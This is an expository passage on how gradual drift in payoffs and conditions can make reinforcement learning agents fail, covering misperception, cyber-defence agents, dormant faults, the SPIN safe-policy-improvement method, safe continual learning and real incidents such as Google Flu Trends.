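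Lee and colleagues offer a theory of fixed environments, without experiments. They also consider human misperception. In their reading of the 2008 bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the bank's condition stayed the same over the final 72 hours while investors' perception of it changed. Drift adds a further danger because it can make a harmless misperception harmful. At p = 0.0001, the true and clipped averages both favour leaving the connection open, so clipping does not affect the choice. Once p passes 0.001, the same error becomes harmful. Similarly, KataGo's misjudgement of rings did no harm until an opponent set out to exploit it.

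Planning for the worst possible outcome would avoid the loss, but Lee and colleagues point out that this can mean avoiding all risky activity. For example, a defender that assumed every connection was hostile would have to shut down the network.

### Three other ways for small changes to cause large losses

A small change in Q-values can switch the chosen action in many places at once. For example, a program that protects 1,000 laptops might respond to a certain warning by either monitoring the laptop or disconnecting it. Monitoring has a Q-value of −1.00 and disconnecting has a Q-value of −1.05, so the program monitors. If monitoring becomes slightly riskier and its Q-value falls to −1.10, the program disconnects every laptop that shows the warning. A look-up table would switch actions at different times in different situations, but a neural network's estimates share weights, so one update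 can switch the action in thousands of situations together.

Switching between two actions of nearly equal estimated value should do little harm if the estimates are right and the choices do not affect one another. But the program learned how harmful it is to cut off a laptop from a period when it rarely did so. Cutting off many laptops changes the payoff of the action, because a thousand employees losing their laptops at once may stop the company from working, whereas one is only a nuisance.

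The second danger comes from states that are hard or impossible to leave. In MiniCAGE, the defender can remove an intruder from a machine without a direct penalty, but only until the intruder gains full control, after which the defender has to restore the machine. Suppose intruders need five steps to gain full control, and the defender has learned to gather evidence for two steps before removing them. If intruders speed up to four steps and then three, removal still works every time and the defender's rewards barely change. When they need only two, removal always comes too late, so a steady drift in the attackers' speed has caused a sudden failure.

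The simulation deducts only 1 point for restoring a machine. A real company can rebuild a machine, but it can't undo the theft of its data. Even a state reversible in principle can be hard to leave, as with the server queues that grew without limit while the agent was still learning to stop duplicating requests.

An agent's mistakes can also spoil the data it learns from. Suppose an agent inspects 100 machines a day and 1 percent of them contain an intruder, so it finds one intrusion a day on average. After several days with few detections, it lowers its estimate of the value of inspections and cuts them to 10 a day. It then finds an intrusion only once in ten days. If its training reward depends on the number of known intrusions, the network now appears ten times safer, which favours inspecting even less. Meanwhile, the intruders it misses can spread. Each round of retraining on these records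 would make the error worse.

### Changes that leave no trace in the data

In that example, the defender still finds an occasional intruder. Some changes produce no evidence at all while the agent follows its usual policy. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change *dormant* if the agent's observations have exactly the same probabilities with and without it:

P(observations | current policy, no change) = P(observations | current policy, change)

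A motor in a robot's arm may weaken while the robot's current job never uses that motor. No statistical test on the robot's ordinary data can detect this, because the data have the same distribution whether the motor is healthy or weak, so any test will raise an alarm equally often in both cases. Collecting more ordinary data or using a more sensitive detector does not help. To detect the fault, the robot has to use the motor on purpose.

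A defender that always removes intruders early never needs to restore a machine from a backup. If the backups stop working, its rewards stay the same until an intruder gains full control and restoration, its last resort, fails. A test restoration would have revealed the fault, but as with the neglected lever, an agent with exploration switched off never tries the action it has stopped using. An operator may well switch exploration off in a live system because random actions are too risky.

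Nguyen and Huynh propose a method that runs such tests before anyone knows which task will come next. The program sends a short test command to one motor and compares the response with those predicted for a healthy motor and a damaged one. It then updates the probability of a fault in each motor and chooses the next test by how much each option should reduce the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis. It also estimates how much strength the faulty motor has left. If it assigns a probability of 100% to a motor working at half strength, it doubles the commands to that motor.

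When the new task arrives, the program predicts its total reward and calculates a cautious lower limit:

lower limit = predicted mean − √((1 − α)/α) · standard deviation

Here α is the accepted probability that the true result will be worse than the limit. At α = 0.1, the limit is three standard deviations below the mean. If the limit is below a required minimum, the program switches to a fallback policy.

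In simulation, the method detected 99.5 percent of faults in a swimming robot and 75 percent in a running one, but only 16.5 percent in a humanoid, compared with 99, 8.5 and 3.5 percent for tests chosen at random. In a comparison across environments, about 15 percent of the method's lower limits were still too high. That share rose to about 27 percent for faults of a severity not included in the calibration data, even though the program used its fallback policy 64 percent of the time.

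The method also assumes that at most one part has changed and that the designers have listed every part that could change. These assumptions are plausible for a robot with eight motors but much less so for a company network, where the next weakness may be in software that nobody thought to list.

### Testing an update before using it

Before replacing a trusted policy, an operator can also demand evidence that the new one will be better. Most such tests assume that past performance predicts future performance. Suppose a new policy would have earned 10, 9, 8 and 7 points over the last four months, while the old one earned a steady 7.5. The new policy has the higher average, 8.5. But if the trend continues, it will earn 6 next month, while the old policy will still earn 7.5.

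*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIN, a method that makes this kind of forecast. SPIN uses one part of its past data to search for a promising policy. It uses the other part to estimate how the new and old policies would have performed in each past episode. It then fits a trend to each set of estimates and forecasts each policy's future performance, with upper and lower limits to show the uncertainty. SPIN adopts the new policy only if the lower limit of the new policy's forecast is above the upper limit of the old policy's. Otherwise it keeps the old policy and collects more data.

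Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. They wanted at most 5 percent of decisions to leave the system worse off than the original policy would have. The table shows how often each method failed.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
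| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignored drift failed most often when drift was slow. Fast drift made past rewards fluctuate so much that a new policy seldom reached the confidence level required for approval, so the system usually kept the old one. Slow drift made the data look consistent, and the test approved policies that were about to become worse. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow changes can be more "deceptive" than fast ones, which contradicts the common view that a method built for fixed conditions is safe when conditions change slowly.

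SPIN assumes that each policy's performance changes smoothly, which is a stronger requirement than smooth changes in the environment. Chandak and colleagues prove that if transition probabilities shift by up to ε in total between episodes, performance can change by as much as

γ · R · ε / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, this comes to 9.9, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 100. A forecast of performance would be useless if changes of that size were common. SPIN also excludes sudden jumps and drift that the agent itself causes, so its guarantee would not cover an attacker who responds to the defence.

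SPIN estimates how a new policy would have done in the past by giving more weight to past actions that the new policy prefers. This requires the old policy to have tried every action with some minimum probability. If the old policy took an action once in a hundred visits and the new policy always takes it, SPIN multiplies the reward that followed it by 100, or by 10,000 after two such actions in a row. The estimates can therefore be extremely noisy. The forecast also won't include any kind of rare loss that is missing from the past data.

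Later work has tried to keep an agent safe while it continues to learn. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested on-policy methods on simulated robots that lost limbs or switched tasks. The safety rules stayed the same, but violations rose when the task changed. For example, a robot arm trained with CPO, a standard safe-learning method, had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug. It broke this rule much more often when it first switched from turning a tap to pressing a button, and violations rose again when it later returned to the button.

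Coursey and colleagues largely prevented these jumps by training an agent with a reward that penalised violations and by discouraging changes to weights that had mattered in earlier tasks. But the agent completed only 14 percent of the arm's tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO. The researchers also told every agent when the task changed, which an operator facing gradual drift could not do.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) offers a firmer guarantee. Its method finds a region of network weights within which the policy provably meets the safety rules on a set of example data. If an update would take the weights outside that region, the program moves them back. In two small grid worlds, this preserved safety on the original task while the agent learned a new one. However, the guarantee covers behaviour that was safe on the original task, so it does not protect against drift that makes that behaviour dangerous.

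### Real incidents

There seems to be no well-documented public case of payoff drift causing a severe failure in a deployed reinforcement learning system. The best-known failures under changing conditions involve other kinds of model, and CSET describes three of them.

- Google built a model in 2008 that predicted flu outbreaks from search queries. By 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google ended the project in 2015. Users had changed how they searched, partly because Google had changed its own product.
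- In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index lost $136 billion in value and recovered three minutes later. CSET partly blames trading algorithms that treated the account as reliable, although the full cause is unknown.
- Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used model of deaths repeatedly made poor forecasts. Governments' responses kept changing both the number of infections and the number of people tested, and therefore the model's data.

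In each case, a previously reliable signal became unreliable. The pandemic forecasts also resemble the defender that inspects fewer machines, because decisions changed the data used for later predictions. But CSET does not describe any of these systems as learning by trial and error from rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about Q-learning.

Public records are too coarse to show whether similar failures have happened in reinforcement learning. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, uses technique labels as broad as "machine learning", which it applies to 19 incidents. Such a label does not show whether a system learned from rewards. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a separate classification links incidents to a system's goals, methods and technical causes of failure. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan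 (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting provides too little information to understand incidents involving AI agents.

Companies also have little reason to publish such failures. If an advertising program gradually bids worse, the company loses money, but outsiders see no accident. Severe failures may also be rare, because many firms train offline, use fallback policies or limit what a learned policy controls.

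Engineers at Microsoft (2026) report a related pattern in large-scale training of AI agents, where problems often build up gradually and become visible only when few options for recovery remain. They describe instability during training, which can occur without any drift in payoffs. To attribute a failure in deployment to drift, investigators would need dated records of the policy, its actions and its rewards, including rewards from before the payoffs changed. They would also need to rule out a software fault, a loss of plasticity and an error present from the start.
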